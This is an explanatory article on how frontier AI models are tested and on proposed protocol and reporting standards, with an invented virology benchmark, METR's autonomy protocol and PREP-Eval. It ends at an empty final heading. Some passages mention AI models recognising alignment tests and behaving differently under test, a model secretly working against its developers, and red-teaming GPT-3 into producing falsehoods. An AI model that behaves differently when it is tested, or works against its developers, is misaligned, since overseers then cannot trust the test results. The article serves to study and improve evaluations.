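# Protocol and reporting standards for testing frontier AI models

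## What are frontier evaluations, protocols and reporting standards?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, are examples. Frontier evaluations are tests that developers and outside specialists run before a release to check such a model for abilities and behaviours that could cause serious harm. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. An evaluation protocol is a document, written before a test, that states what the testers will test, how they will test it and how they will analyse the results. A reporting standard is a list of what they should publish afterwards. Researchers have proposed both for AI, borrowing in part from clinical trials.

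### Kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs some kind of task, such as fixing software or answering graduate-level science questions. Many capability evaluations have nothing to do with danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, distinguishes safety evaluations, which measure capabilities or behaviours that bear on safety, from commercial evaluations, which mostly measure performance. A dangerous capability evaluation is both a capability evaluation and a safety evaluation. It is a structured test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

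A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, rather than whether it can. A safeguard evaluation measures how well a developer's protections hold up. It is easy to misread one kind of evaluation as another, because a high score is worrying in a test of harmful knowledge but reassuring in a test of refusals. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the outside evaluator SecureBio measured what an OpenAI model knew about biology after OpenAI switched off its content filters for the test. SecureBio tested the safeguards separately after a limited release and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk requests and properly answered 99% of harmless ones.

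Evaluations also differ in method. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks with fixed scoring, so that testers can compare models. In red-teaming, people, usually experts, act as adversaries and look for flaws. An uplift study is an experiment with human participants that measures a model's contribution by comparing the results of a group that uses the model with those of a control group that has, for example, only web search. Benchmarks are the easiest of these to follow from start to finish.

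### An invented benchmark, from question to verdict

Suppose a developer, Halden, wants to know whether its new model, H-4, could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The example is invented, but the difficulties are real. Halden's testers will make ten choices in reaching an answer, and any of them could change the answer.

Nobody can safely test the real thing, so the testers decide to measure skill at troubleshooting virology experiments instead (choice 1). They reason that beginners fail mostly at the laboratory bench, where experiments go wrong for reasons that textbooks leave out. The worked examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 28-item standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), use much the same reasoning. If beginners get stuck somewhere else, such as at obtaining materials, H-4's score will have little bearing on the original question, however carefully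 the testers measure it. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers want it to measure.

The testers write 250 questions, or items, and name the set LabFix. The Virology Capabilities Test, a real benchmark from SecureBio, has 322. Each LabFix item describes a failed experiment and offers five explanations, one of them correct. Choice 2 is which experiments to include and how hard to make the items. Choice 3 is the answer format. A model that guesses blindly will get about 20% on five-option questions, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the options can also contain accidental clues. Open-ended questions avoid that, but a person or an automated grader has to grade the answers. Anthropic acknowledges in its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 that the automated grader for a DNA-design test may reject some valid approaches and pass designs that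 would not work in biology.

Choice 4 is which version of H-4 to test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these refusals hide what a model can do. Some therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals. SecureBio found that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while the helpful-only version set a record score. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from a helpful-only snapshot that was earlier than the model it released. Halden has no helpful-only version ready, so its testers switch off the external filters and leave the trained refusals in place.

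Elicitation (choice 5) is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. It can greatly affect scores. The ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 63% on its puzzle-game benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, and at 99% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test (figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). Higher spending does not explain the gap, since R&D World reports that the run with the different harness cost $18,817 and the standard run cost $26,098.

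Halden's testers try out prompts on 50 of the LabFix items and keep the other 200 for the score. Had they tuned their prompts on the scored items, they could have inflated the result. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. (Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, but it adds that the absolute number matters more.)

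H-4 gets 112 of the 200 questions right, gets 64 wrong and declines to answer 24. Its score depends on how the testers treat refusals (choice 6). It is 112/200, or 56%, if refusals count as wrong answers, and 112/176, or about 64%, if they are left out. The lower figure is what a user of this version would get. The higher one is a guess at what someone who had found a way round the refusals would get, and it is unreliable if the model refused mostly the hard questions. SecureBio publishes scores both ways for some tests, and its results show why leaving refusals out needs care. Claude Opus 4 outscored a pre-release GPT-5.5 on a test about human pathogens, but only on the few questions left after Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the test.

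Halden ran the test once. If it had run the test ten times, it would have had to choose one number to represent the ten results (choice 7). The mean describes typical behaviour, while the maximum shows the worst case the testers saw, which may matter more for a weapons-related ability. In an illustration by McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its highest-scoring run.

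The testers need a rule-out threshold, a score below which they will conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Halden sets it at 60% (choice 8), the score of human novices in another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples. Answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than novices on the questions very likely lacks expert-level skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and a reason to test further. The threshold would be different if it were based on a different human comparison group. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average, which is only 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on that test.

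Choice 9 is what to do about chance. With *n* = 200 questions and a score of *p* = 0.56, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.56 ± 0.07,

or roughly 49% to 63%. If Halden's rule is that the score must fall below 60%, H-4 is in the clear. If the rule is that the whole interval must fall below 60%, it is not.

Real results can also fall this close to a threshold. Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and that seems right, but if the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved each model to the other side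 of it. Perhaps partly for such reasons, developers rely on thresholds to different degrees. Since February 2026, Anthropic has given less weight to pass-or-fail thresholds and more to its overall judgement of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's earlier reports.

The developer then states the result in a model report (also called a system card or model card), the document where it publishes a model's test results. How to word the result is choice 10. Halden could write, "H-4 scored 56% on LabFix, below our rule-out threshold, so we conclude that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill." It could also write, "H-4 was right on 64% of the questions it answered, and we cannot rule out expert-level skill." Both statements are consistent with the same 200 answers. After its tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic wrote cautiously that the results "support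 the assessment that the model's capabilities may cross the CB-1 threshold". CB-1 is its label for significant help to people with basic technical training.

### Four documents

Someone who reads only Halden's first sentence cannot tell whether the testers decided to count refusals as wrong answers before seeing the results or after noticing that the other method gave 64%. Four documents would help, each addressing a different part of this problem.

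The protocol is the plan for the whole test, and it helps prevent poor planning. Testers who have to write down how they will treat a model's refusals will notice if they have no policy, while there is still time to make one and for colleagues to object to it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues write in *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations, that evaluators rarely explain such decisions in full.

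The statistical analysis plan is the part of the protocol that fixes the main measure, the number of items and runs, the statistical tests and the decision rule. It is meant to stop testers from trying several analyses and keeping the one they like. A test is confirmatory if testers fixed the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the data. It is exploratory if they chose or changed their methods or questions based on the results, which is acceptable as long as everyone knows the test is exploratory.

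A plan kept only in Halden's files proves little to outsiders, because Halden can rewrite it. Halden can address this by pre-registering the test, which means filing a time-stamped protocol with a public repository or a trusted third party before anyone knows the results. Readers, or the third party, can later compare the plan with the report. The testers may still depart from the plan, but Carro and colleagues want them to document and explain any departures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the term more loosely, to mean writing, reviewing and approving the experiments before testers start work with the model. This is good practice, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders a date they can check.

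The final report is for readers who did not take part in the evaluation. A score of 56% means very little to them without the number of items, the model version, the treatment of refusals and the margin of error. Some details, such as questions about particular pathogens, are too hazardous to publish. For these, McCaslin and colleagues suggest an attestation, in which the developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement that it has seen them.

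Medicine has one checklist for the protocol of a randomised trial, SPIRIT, and another for the report of the finished trial, CONSORT. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items as the minimum for a protocol, including the trial's registration, its main outcomes, the reasoning behind the number of participants, the handling of missing data and how investigators will announce changes to the plan. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the report, including important changes made after the trial began, with reasons, and a distinction between the analyses that investigators planned and those they thought of later. A "SPIRIT-like" protocol for an AI test therefore covers an agreed minimum of items before testing starts. In an AI test, the model version and its elicitation take roughly the place of the treatment, and refusals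 raise the same problem as missing data. The test need not be a randomised trial, though an uplift study can be one.

### Good reports of bad tests

All of this concerns what testers write down, and a well-described test can still be a bad one. If the LabFix questions had leaked into H-4's training data, Halden could publish a complete and honest account of a worthless score. Halden could also run an excellent test and tell the public only that H-4 "performed below our threshold". McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a model report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, provided that it contains what outside reviewers need to discover the flaws. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that registering a plan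 does not guarantee better construct validity either.

Anthropic's report on its test of evading DNA-order checks is informative even though the test itself is doubtful. The company published the pass criteria and the result (Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten), and said it increasingly doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work in biology. It plans to drop the test. The report shows readers how little they can rely on the result, and good reporting can't do much more than that for a weak test.

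## Why do researchers call for an evaluation science?

Developers began to tie release decisions to test results before anyone had shown that the tests were reliable enough for that purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, raised this problem in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024). Many companies' safety policies already relied on evals (short for evaluations), and Apollo thought that laws might do so too. A company that had to hold back a model could lose a great deal of money and might fight the decision in court, and Apollo did not think the evals of the time would withstand such a challenge.

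### The gap between use and evidence

Much of Apollo's evidence concerned prompts. Apollo cited a finding that small changes in formatting could move the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could shift a score by about 5 points. A 5-point increase would raise Halden's invented model, H-4, from 56% to above its 60% threshold.

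Ruling out a dangerous ability is also difficult because testers need to know the most that a model can do, and every new prompting technique casts doubt on earlier low scores. Apollo gives the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. Google's Gemini Ultra took the record from OpenAI's GPT-4 with a new way of combining many attempts at each question. When both models gave the majority answer from 32 attempts, GPT-4 was still ahead. Days later, Microsoft published another technique and narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record. The problem persists with newer models, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same puzzle games show.

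Apollo contrasted this with ordinary product testing. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to see when the material wears out, and they test aircraft materials for fatigue across a range of temperatures and humidity levels. People can rely on such tests because the tests predict what will happen in use.

Apollo thinks AI testing could mature the way aviation did. In the early 1900s, pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly reliably, and there were few agreed practices. Between about 1920 and 1950, companies, governments and others settled on basic norms, with the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the founding of an international aviation body in 1944 as landmarks. Safety standards were backed by statistical analysis and enforced through detailed regulation only after about 1960. Apollo calls a field at this last stage "ready for law". Its practitioners can say how much of the range of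 possible inputs a test covers (a single prompt covers almost nothing), whether a rerun will give the same result, and how well results on today's systems predict the behaviour of later ones. They may even be able to say that the chance of a bad outcome in normal use is below 1 in 10,000.

The post offers no method for getting such answers. It calls for public funders and the big laboratories to pay for research, and for scientists and lawmakers to start talking early. In separate comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Apollo Research made a more modest request for standard definitions of an evaluation, a red-teaming exercise and a benchmark.

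### What the first readers objected to

*2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), an issue of a newsletter for researchers, applauded Apollo's call for an evaluation science but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Earlier issues had already covered related work. *2023 July "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Schellaert, Hernandez-Orallo and Zhou, 2023) pointed readers to a report in *Science* on how researchers should report AI test results, and *2023 November "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Schellaert, Orallo and colleagues, 2023) listed a paper on applying psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, to general-purpose AI. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) traces similar complaints about unclear scope and goals back to 1981. The charge of reinventing the wheel is only partly fair, because Apollo's post cites earlier work on model cards, auditing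 and cognitive tests for language models, though it does not mention psychometrics.

One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of the post, *We need a science of evals*, thought it lumped capability tests and propensity tests together. The commenter would have divided capability tests further by who brings the ability out: people with today's tools, people with the better tools of a few years from now, or the model itself, if it were secretly working against its developers. To the commenter, a general science of propensity tests seemed too broad to be workable. Apollo partly agreed, saying progress would need such subcategories, but it kept the broad title because every kind of eval needs some reason for confidence in its results. The distinction between capability and propensity matters a good deal when writing a protocol. Halden's 60% threshold makes some sense for an ability but none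 for a tendency, since a model that deceives its users in 5% of tests is not safe just because it scores below the threshold.

Other commenters objected to the comparison with aircraft. An engineer has to show that a plane can safely fly a given distance, whereas an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger has to show that nobody could get the model to do a certain thing by any means. Few existing safety standards require anything similar. Planes are also safe partly because airlines keep them within the conditions they were designed for, which a few variables can describe. People use language models in circumstances that vary in far more ways. One commenter concluded that it might be better for evaluators to get good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly, and for developers to restrict where their systems operate.

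Apollo replied that the right comparison was with a statement such as "this wing material fails once in 10 million flight miles within this temperature range", and that the greater complexity of AI was no reason not to try. It also expected people to treat "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as reassurance, despite any caveats. Apollo's argument is stronger on this last point, because a rule-out threshold turns that inference into a procedure, so someone has to work out when the inference is sound.

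The same commenter worried that Apollo had its priorities in the wrong order, arguing that the standards a field can have depend on what its objects of study turn out to be like. A field that copies engineers' safety practices, on this view, may neglect the basic problem, which is that nobody can predict much about these models. Apollo answered that prediction was the purpose, and that the post would do more harm than good if readers took it as a call for standardised numbers. Apollo Research's later *An opinionated evals reading list* supports this answer, since the work it praises most warmly as "science of evals" is about predicting the performance of larger models from the benchmark scores of others in the same family.

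### Gamed tests and narrow tests

Two academics took up the theme in 2024, and both gave reasons to be careful about what gets standardised. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, began with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the laboratory emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode for as long as it lasted. On the road they emitted about 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. The regulators had a precise standard, and it failed because it did not forbid behaving differently under test. (Apollo has since reported that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often recognises alignment tests as tests, which makes the comparison uncomfortably close.)

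Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford who helped to create the UK's AI safety institute, encountered the problem on a smaller scale while running a contest for software that finds brain tumours on scans. If the organisers penalised false alarms, a program could win by never reporting a tumour. They closed that loophole and others, but contestants found new ones, so the organisers revised the measure for the following year. Gal advises assuming that someone wants to break the test, and having one group design the measure and another attack the model.

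*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) responds to Apollo and argues that AI testing has a more basic problem than a lack of rigour. Most AI tests measure performance, meaning the share of a set of tasks that a system gets right, which depends on how hard the tasks are. Burden wants tests to measure an underlying capability instead, so that they can predict results on new tasks. For example, a tester would report the largest maze that a system can reliably solve, rather than that it solved 80% of a collection of mazes. Psychologists measure capability in this way using item response theory, which relates the chance of success to the difficulty of each question. The method transfers imperfectly to AI because psychologists usually estimate difficulty from the results of a large and fairly stable population, whereas AI systems are few and change constantly.

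Burden warned that the field was setting its norms, and that testing that consists mostly of looking for faults might become the standard simply because large companies had adopted it. A red team's failure to find faults does not show that the model has none. If the developer retrains the model to fix any faults the team does find, the result is in effect a new system, and the search has to start again.

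### Lessons from drugs, cars and thermometers

By March 2025, researchers at AI companies were also calling for an evaluation science. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), written by a group with members at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, argues that to count as a science, AI testing would need theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the test, and a habit of refining those instruments over time. It describes benchmarks as nearly the opposite, because people build them quickly and expect them to be obsolete within months.

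Researchers base their proposals on the history of other industries. They argue that measurements should track what happens in real use, so products should be monitored after release as well as before. For example, reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could inflame the heart, and the authorities then adjusted the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. AI testing included little measurement of this kind. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.

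Weidinger and colleagues also want measures to change as understanding improves. In Europe, the idea of a safe car widened to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and their builders learned more about what temperature is while making them agree. For AI, the group suggests splitting a vague target such as "misinformation" into separate studies of whether a model's statements are true, whether people believe them and how they spread.

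The group's remaining proposal is for institutions and money. Running HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, whereas older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. The group takes the US regulators of drugs and road safety as examples to follow. The campaigner Ralph Nader, whom the group cites on cars, gave the credit to enforced standards, backed by regular measurement and the recall of millions of vehicles. These examples show what an agency can do with money and legal powers, but not how much a written test method would achieve without enforcement.

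Later proposals were narrower. McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2025 that uplift studies had no reporting standards of their own, and pointed researchers to SPIRIT, CONSORT and a guideline on the statistics of clinical trials. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote 33 guidelines for such studies in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They found the medical checklists useful but a poor fit, because they are written for treatments that stay the same throughout a trial. In an AI study, a developer may update the model halfway through, and members of the control group may use a chatbot at home without telling the researchers. Kelly and colleagues also found that people disagree on what "uplift" means. The think tank RAND counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's institute means help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has used the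 word for the difference between one model version and the next.

### Could standards fix immature methods in place?

Most of these calls argue that the field needs standards because its tests are weak. *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, says that common methods need more research and concludes, "Therefore, standards development is critical". But a need for research does not by itself justify developing standards. NIST wrote in its 2024 plan for AI standards that foundational technical work typically has to come before a formal standard. Yet the same plan listed measurement methods among the topics ready for standardisation, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), while Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature".

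Apollo's history of aviation suggests that a field need not mature before it is regulated. The Air Commerce Act came more than thirty years before the statistics that Apollo associates with a mature field. But early aviation regulators could learn from crashes where their rules were wrong. If a test wrongly finds that a model can't help with biological weapons, the error may go unnoticed until it is far too late to prevent harm, so early mistakes in AI standards could last longer.

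The effects of a standard depend on what it fixes. Suppose a government had adopted LabFix, Halden's invented set of virology questions, as its official test, with a threshold of 60%. Every developer would then have a reason to do well on LabFix in particular, and all their results would share the weaknesses of its questions. A company legally required to run a test could not simply drop it after losing confidence in the scores, as Anthropic plans to do with its test of evading DNA-order checks. Revision would also be slow. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) puts the usual time for developing an international ISO standard at about three years, and suggests that companies first reach a partial agreement through a lighter body. One LessWrong commenter raised a worse possibility, that the "mature" science might be missing something and need another breakthrough.

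A rule that testers must state their model version, their prompts and their treatment of refusals carries much less of this risk. Testers can record how they treated refusals without knowing the best way to treat them, and many such records are part of what researchers need to find out which choices matter. The rule can also change as the field does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes open drafts and repeated revision in response to the same "too early" objection in the related study of models' inner workings. It adds that without standards, a field may become too varied to organise later. The calls for an evaluation science therefore support standards for protocols and reports better than they support an official set of tests.

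It is less certain whether such standards would improve the tests themselves. Weidinger and colleagues think that forms shape behaviour, because more researchers began to break down results by demographic group once model cards had a space for them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), who collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers in *Evaluation Cards*, are less hopeful about forms filled in by hand, which they say are not widely used. Their system gathers what evaluators have already published and leaves promises made before a test to pre-registration. *Rigor in AI* (2025) says that shared evaluation standards revived research on search engines, but expresses doubt that standards alone make researchers report their choices or think about them. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (October 2026) says that many testers still start without stating what they are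 testing.

There is little direct evidence that these standards work. Kelly and colleagues say that their guidelines have not been piloted and that no one has yet shown whether following them improves a study. In January 2026, NIST outlined a way to test whether an AI standard meets its goals by measuring its effects before, during and after its development.

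## What should be written down before a test begins?

PREP-Eval is the most detailed template for an AI evaluation protocol so far, and Carro and colleagues believe it is the first to cover an evaluation step by step. Testers complete the first three of its six phases and pre-register what they have written before they collect any data. They add a final report at the end of the sixth phase.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

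Each phase has between two and four tasks, and each task leaves something in writing.

| Phase | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | 1.1 Determine the purpose | Background, glossary, project goals, signs of success |
| | 1.2 Set technical objectives | The exact system under test, the metrics, the acceptable uncertainty |
| | 1.3 Assess the situation | Inventory of people, data and computing; constraints; risks, with a contingency plan for each |
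| 2. Design | 2.1 Identify possible methods | List of candidate tests, with strengths and limitations |
| | 2.2 Select methods | The choice of test, with reasons |
| | 2.3 Specify the analysis | Main result, statistics, treatment of uncertainty |
| 3. Project plan | 3.1 Write the plan | Stages, timeline and deliverables, after comments from the team |
| | 3.2 Pre-register | Time-stamped copy of everything so far, without sensitive details |
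| 4. Data collection | 4.1 Set up and pilot | Working materials, grading rules, a log of changes |
| | 4.2 Collect the data | Raw outputs, with model version, settings and errors |
| | 4.3 Prepare the data | Clean, labelled dataset |
| 5. Analysis | 5.1 Explore the data | Plots, anomalies, reasons for any change to the analysis |
| | 5.2 Run the planned analysis | Scores, breakdowns, statistical tests |
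| | 5.3 Check and refine | Margins of error, checks of assumptions, a log of adjustments |
| 6. Conclusions and review | 6.1 Draw conclusions | Findings and their limits, judged against the goals in phase 1 |
| | 6.2 Review the process | Lessons, reusable data and tools |
| | 6.3 Decide next steps | Decisions on further tests, deployment and publication |
| | 6.4 Complete the registration | Final report, with reasons for every departure from the plan |

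Carro and colleagues supply 38 checklists, 24 of which belong to the phases before data collection. Eleven cover the situation assessment, where testers answer questions such as whether their access to the model is reliable and what they will do if the first results are inconclusive. The order of the phases is not strict. Testers who discover in phase 2 that no suitable benchmark exists may have to go back to phase 1 and rethink their goals.

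Carro and colleagues separate project goals (task 1.1) from technical objectives (task 1.2) because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying what the result is for. Halden, the invented developer, has a goal of finding out whether it can release its model H-4 without extra protection against misuse in biology. Its technical objective is to estimate how many of its LabFix questions H-4 can answer. Writing the two separately makes it obvious that the LabFix score is a stand-in for the answer to the release question, and that someone has to justify using it that way.

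Carro and colleagues also give an invented example about face recognition. The project goal is to tell a country's authorities whether a new system is better than the one their police already use to find suspects in recordings from airports and stations. The technical objective is to estimate five measures of accuracy for both systems to within 1%, including for separate groups by gender, age and race. The plan calls for 1,500 faces, ten for each of 150 combinations.

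This plan contains two mistakes that Carro and colleagues do not mention. A thousand hours of video at one snapshot a second comes to 3.6 million snapshots, not 360,000. Ten faces per group are also too few, because a single face that the system never recognises would lower that group's hit rate by about ten percentage points. Mistakes like these are a good reason to write plans down. The team has set aside its second and third weeks for comments from experts and stakeholders, who could catch both errors before most of the $100,000 budget is spent.

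Task 2.3 involves choosing an "estimator". In statistics, an estimator is a rule for working out an unknown quantity from data. Carro and colleagues use the word for the main result of any evaluation. This can range from an average benchmark score to a model of a system's abilities that predicts how it will do on new tasks, which is what Burden wanted from AI testing. Halden's two ways of scoring refusals are different estimators, so it should choose between them in phase 2.

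The idea matters more for red-teaming. Red teams often try to find as many flaws as they can, but Carro and colleagues want them to estimate risk, based on how likely the flaws are to appear and how much harm they would do. Forty successful attacks could mean that the model is very weak or that the red team was very patient, depending on how many attempts the team made.

PREP-Eval takes its structure from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a large consortium developed in the late 1990s. Carro and colleagues kept its hierarchy of phases and tasks and its practice of ending each step with a document, and they drew much of their phase 1 from its "business understanding" phase. PREP-Eval has to cover more experimental design because AI testers usually have to produce their data by experiment, whereas data miners mostly analyse existing data. Carro and colleagues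 also added a pre-registration step, borrowed from medicine and the experimental sciences. They attribute CRISP-DM's long life to its simplicity. Its popularity suggests that busy teams will tolerate a template of this kind, but not necessarily that the template improves their projects.

### Red-teaming GPT-3, with hindsight

Carro and colleagues worked through six cases, five of which are real studies by other researchers. In one of these studies, from 2023, Casper and colleagues red-teamed GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to find prompts that would make it produce false statements. They began without any tool for recognising falsehoods, so they collected 20,000 varied sentences from the model and had human annotators label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. They trained classifiers on these labels. They then used reinforcement learning to train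 a prompt generator, rewarding it for varied prompts that led GPT-3 to write things the classifiers judged false. GPT-3 responded with obvious falsehoods to 74% of the generated prompts, compared with 30% of ordinary ones.

When Carro and colleagues fitted this study into their six phases, they found several gaps. Nobody had registered a plan. The researchers wanted their prompts to be diverse but had no measure of diversity for judging whether they had succeeded, and the generator wrote mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama. They did not break the results down by topic either, so readers can't tell whether the method would work as well for science. (The researchers also graded the final completions themselves, which Carro and colleagues record without comment.)

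The published results had no margin of error. With 100 prompts, the usual approximation gives a range of 65% to 83% around the 74% result. The rise from 30% is far too large to be chance, but the results do not show that the rate is above 70%, the target in Carro and colleagues' version of the plan. They reconstructed that plan from the published paper and warn that they may have misread some details of the studies they used. Without a registered plan, readers cannot check whether the 70% target came before the 74% result.

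A careful reviewer could have found most of these gaps without PREP-Eval, but only after the work was finished. If the researchers had followed the protocol, they would have found the diversity problem during task 1.2, before they paid anyone to label 20,000 sentences.

A red team must also make some choices that do not arise with a benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends pre-registering the categories of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. The GPT-3 study was incomplete by these standards too, although it was research and no release depended on it.

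### METR's example protocol

PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, does not cover how to use results to decide whether to deploy a model, because so much depends on the context. A 1% error rate may be acceptable in software that sorts images but catastrophic in a self-driving car. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, went further in an example protocol published in March 2024.

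METR's autonomy protocol is meant to catch AI systems that could carry out seriously harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. METR warns that it would miss a model that only gives dangerous advice, so it could not be used to answer Halden's question about viruses. A small team should be able to complete the procedure in about a month for less than $2 million. METR thought a month was a reasonable time to pause a release. Ten such evaluations a year would cost $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this might start to strain the budgets of the smallest frontier laboratories.

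The testers first improve the model's prompts, tools and fine-tuning on a set of practice tasks, until another team could not quickly and predictably do better. They then run the model on separate test tasks, budgeting at least twice as much for computing on each task as a person would be paid to do it. Afterwards, someone reads the records of the failed runs to check whether the task or the software was at fault.

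To combine the results, METR sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 those of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on by factors of four up to level 6, which covers 64 to 256 hours and includes turning a network of computers into a botnet. The testers work out the model's average success rate at each level and add up the seven averages to get *L*. The model's time horizon in hours is then

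*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the last two. These add up to 3.34, so the model's score is 4^3.34 minutes, which is about 103 minutes or 1.7 hours. Because each level has equal weight, METR can add tasks to a level later without expecting the scores to shift.

The single number can mislead. Another of METR's hypothetical models fails 30% of the tasks that take a person several minutes, but it still scores 2.8 hours because it succeeds at 20% of the month-long ones. METR tells testers to distrust a score that comes from a profile like this.

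METR averages over repeated runs instead of taking the best one, for two reasons that bear on Halden's choice between the mean and the maximum. Most of METR's tasks are routine steps that an AI system would have to perform reliably, and a system that manages each step 10% of the time will almost never get through dozens of them in a row. The best run also varies a lot by chance, so testers could repeat an evaluation until they got the result they wanted. METR would treat a task such as building a biological weapon differently, since a single success in many attempts could be enough. For such tasks, it suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide this between attempts.

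The protocol also has a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold, but the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold. The developer must either rerun all the tasks, with a statistical correction for stopping when the result looks good, or treat the model as above the threshold.

Finally, METR ties scores to actions, such as storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which someone might steal), using the model internally, deploying it or building a larger one. A developer decides how much risk is tolerable, estimates what score would make each action too risky, and raises the model's score to allow for improvements that others might make later. METR gave only one figure of its own, as "a very conservative ante". It thought that if a model's horizon was under an hour, none of these actions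 was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

METR thought that when a model crossed a threshold, the right response would often be to pause and build better tests, because the existing ones were crude. But it acknowledged that a developer under pressure to release could design the new tests to produce the result it wanted, and the public would lose the accountability that the original commitment was supposed to provide. METR called for independent experts to examine any replacement tests but left the details open.

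METR labelled the protocol version 0.1, and parts of it are now out of date. Today's frontier models are far past the one-hour mark, so METR's single figure can no longer be used to clear them. The tasks behind METR's later time-horizon measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and it has had to build longer ones. Its headline figure is now the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% success rate, which might seem more relevant to some dangers, would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. METR has also begun to look beyond single models. One of its aims is to assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, according to its *November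 2025 progress report* (2025).

### RAND's list of suggestions

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is closer to a checklist than a procedure. Paskov and colleagues organise their advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They drew it from fields including statistics, economics and biology, and wrote it partly for developers whose models fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk. They recommend pre-registration at the design stage as a gold standard, but Carro and colleagues, whose group includes Paskov, note that the advice gives few details of how to do it. PREP-Eval supplies those details for tests of AI systems themselves, but RAND's list also covers uplift studies.

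### A plan for LabFix

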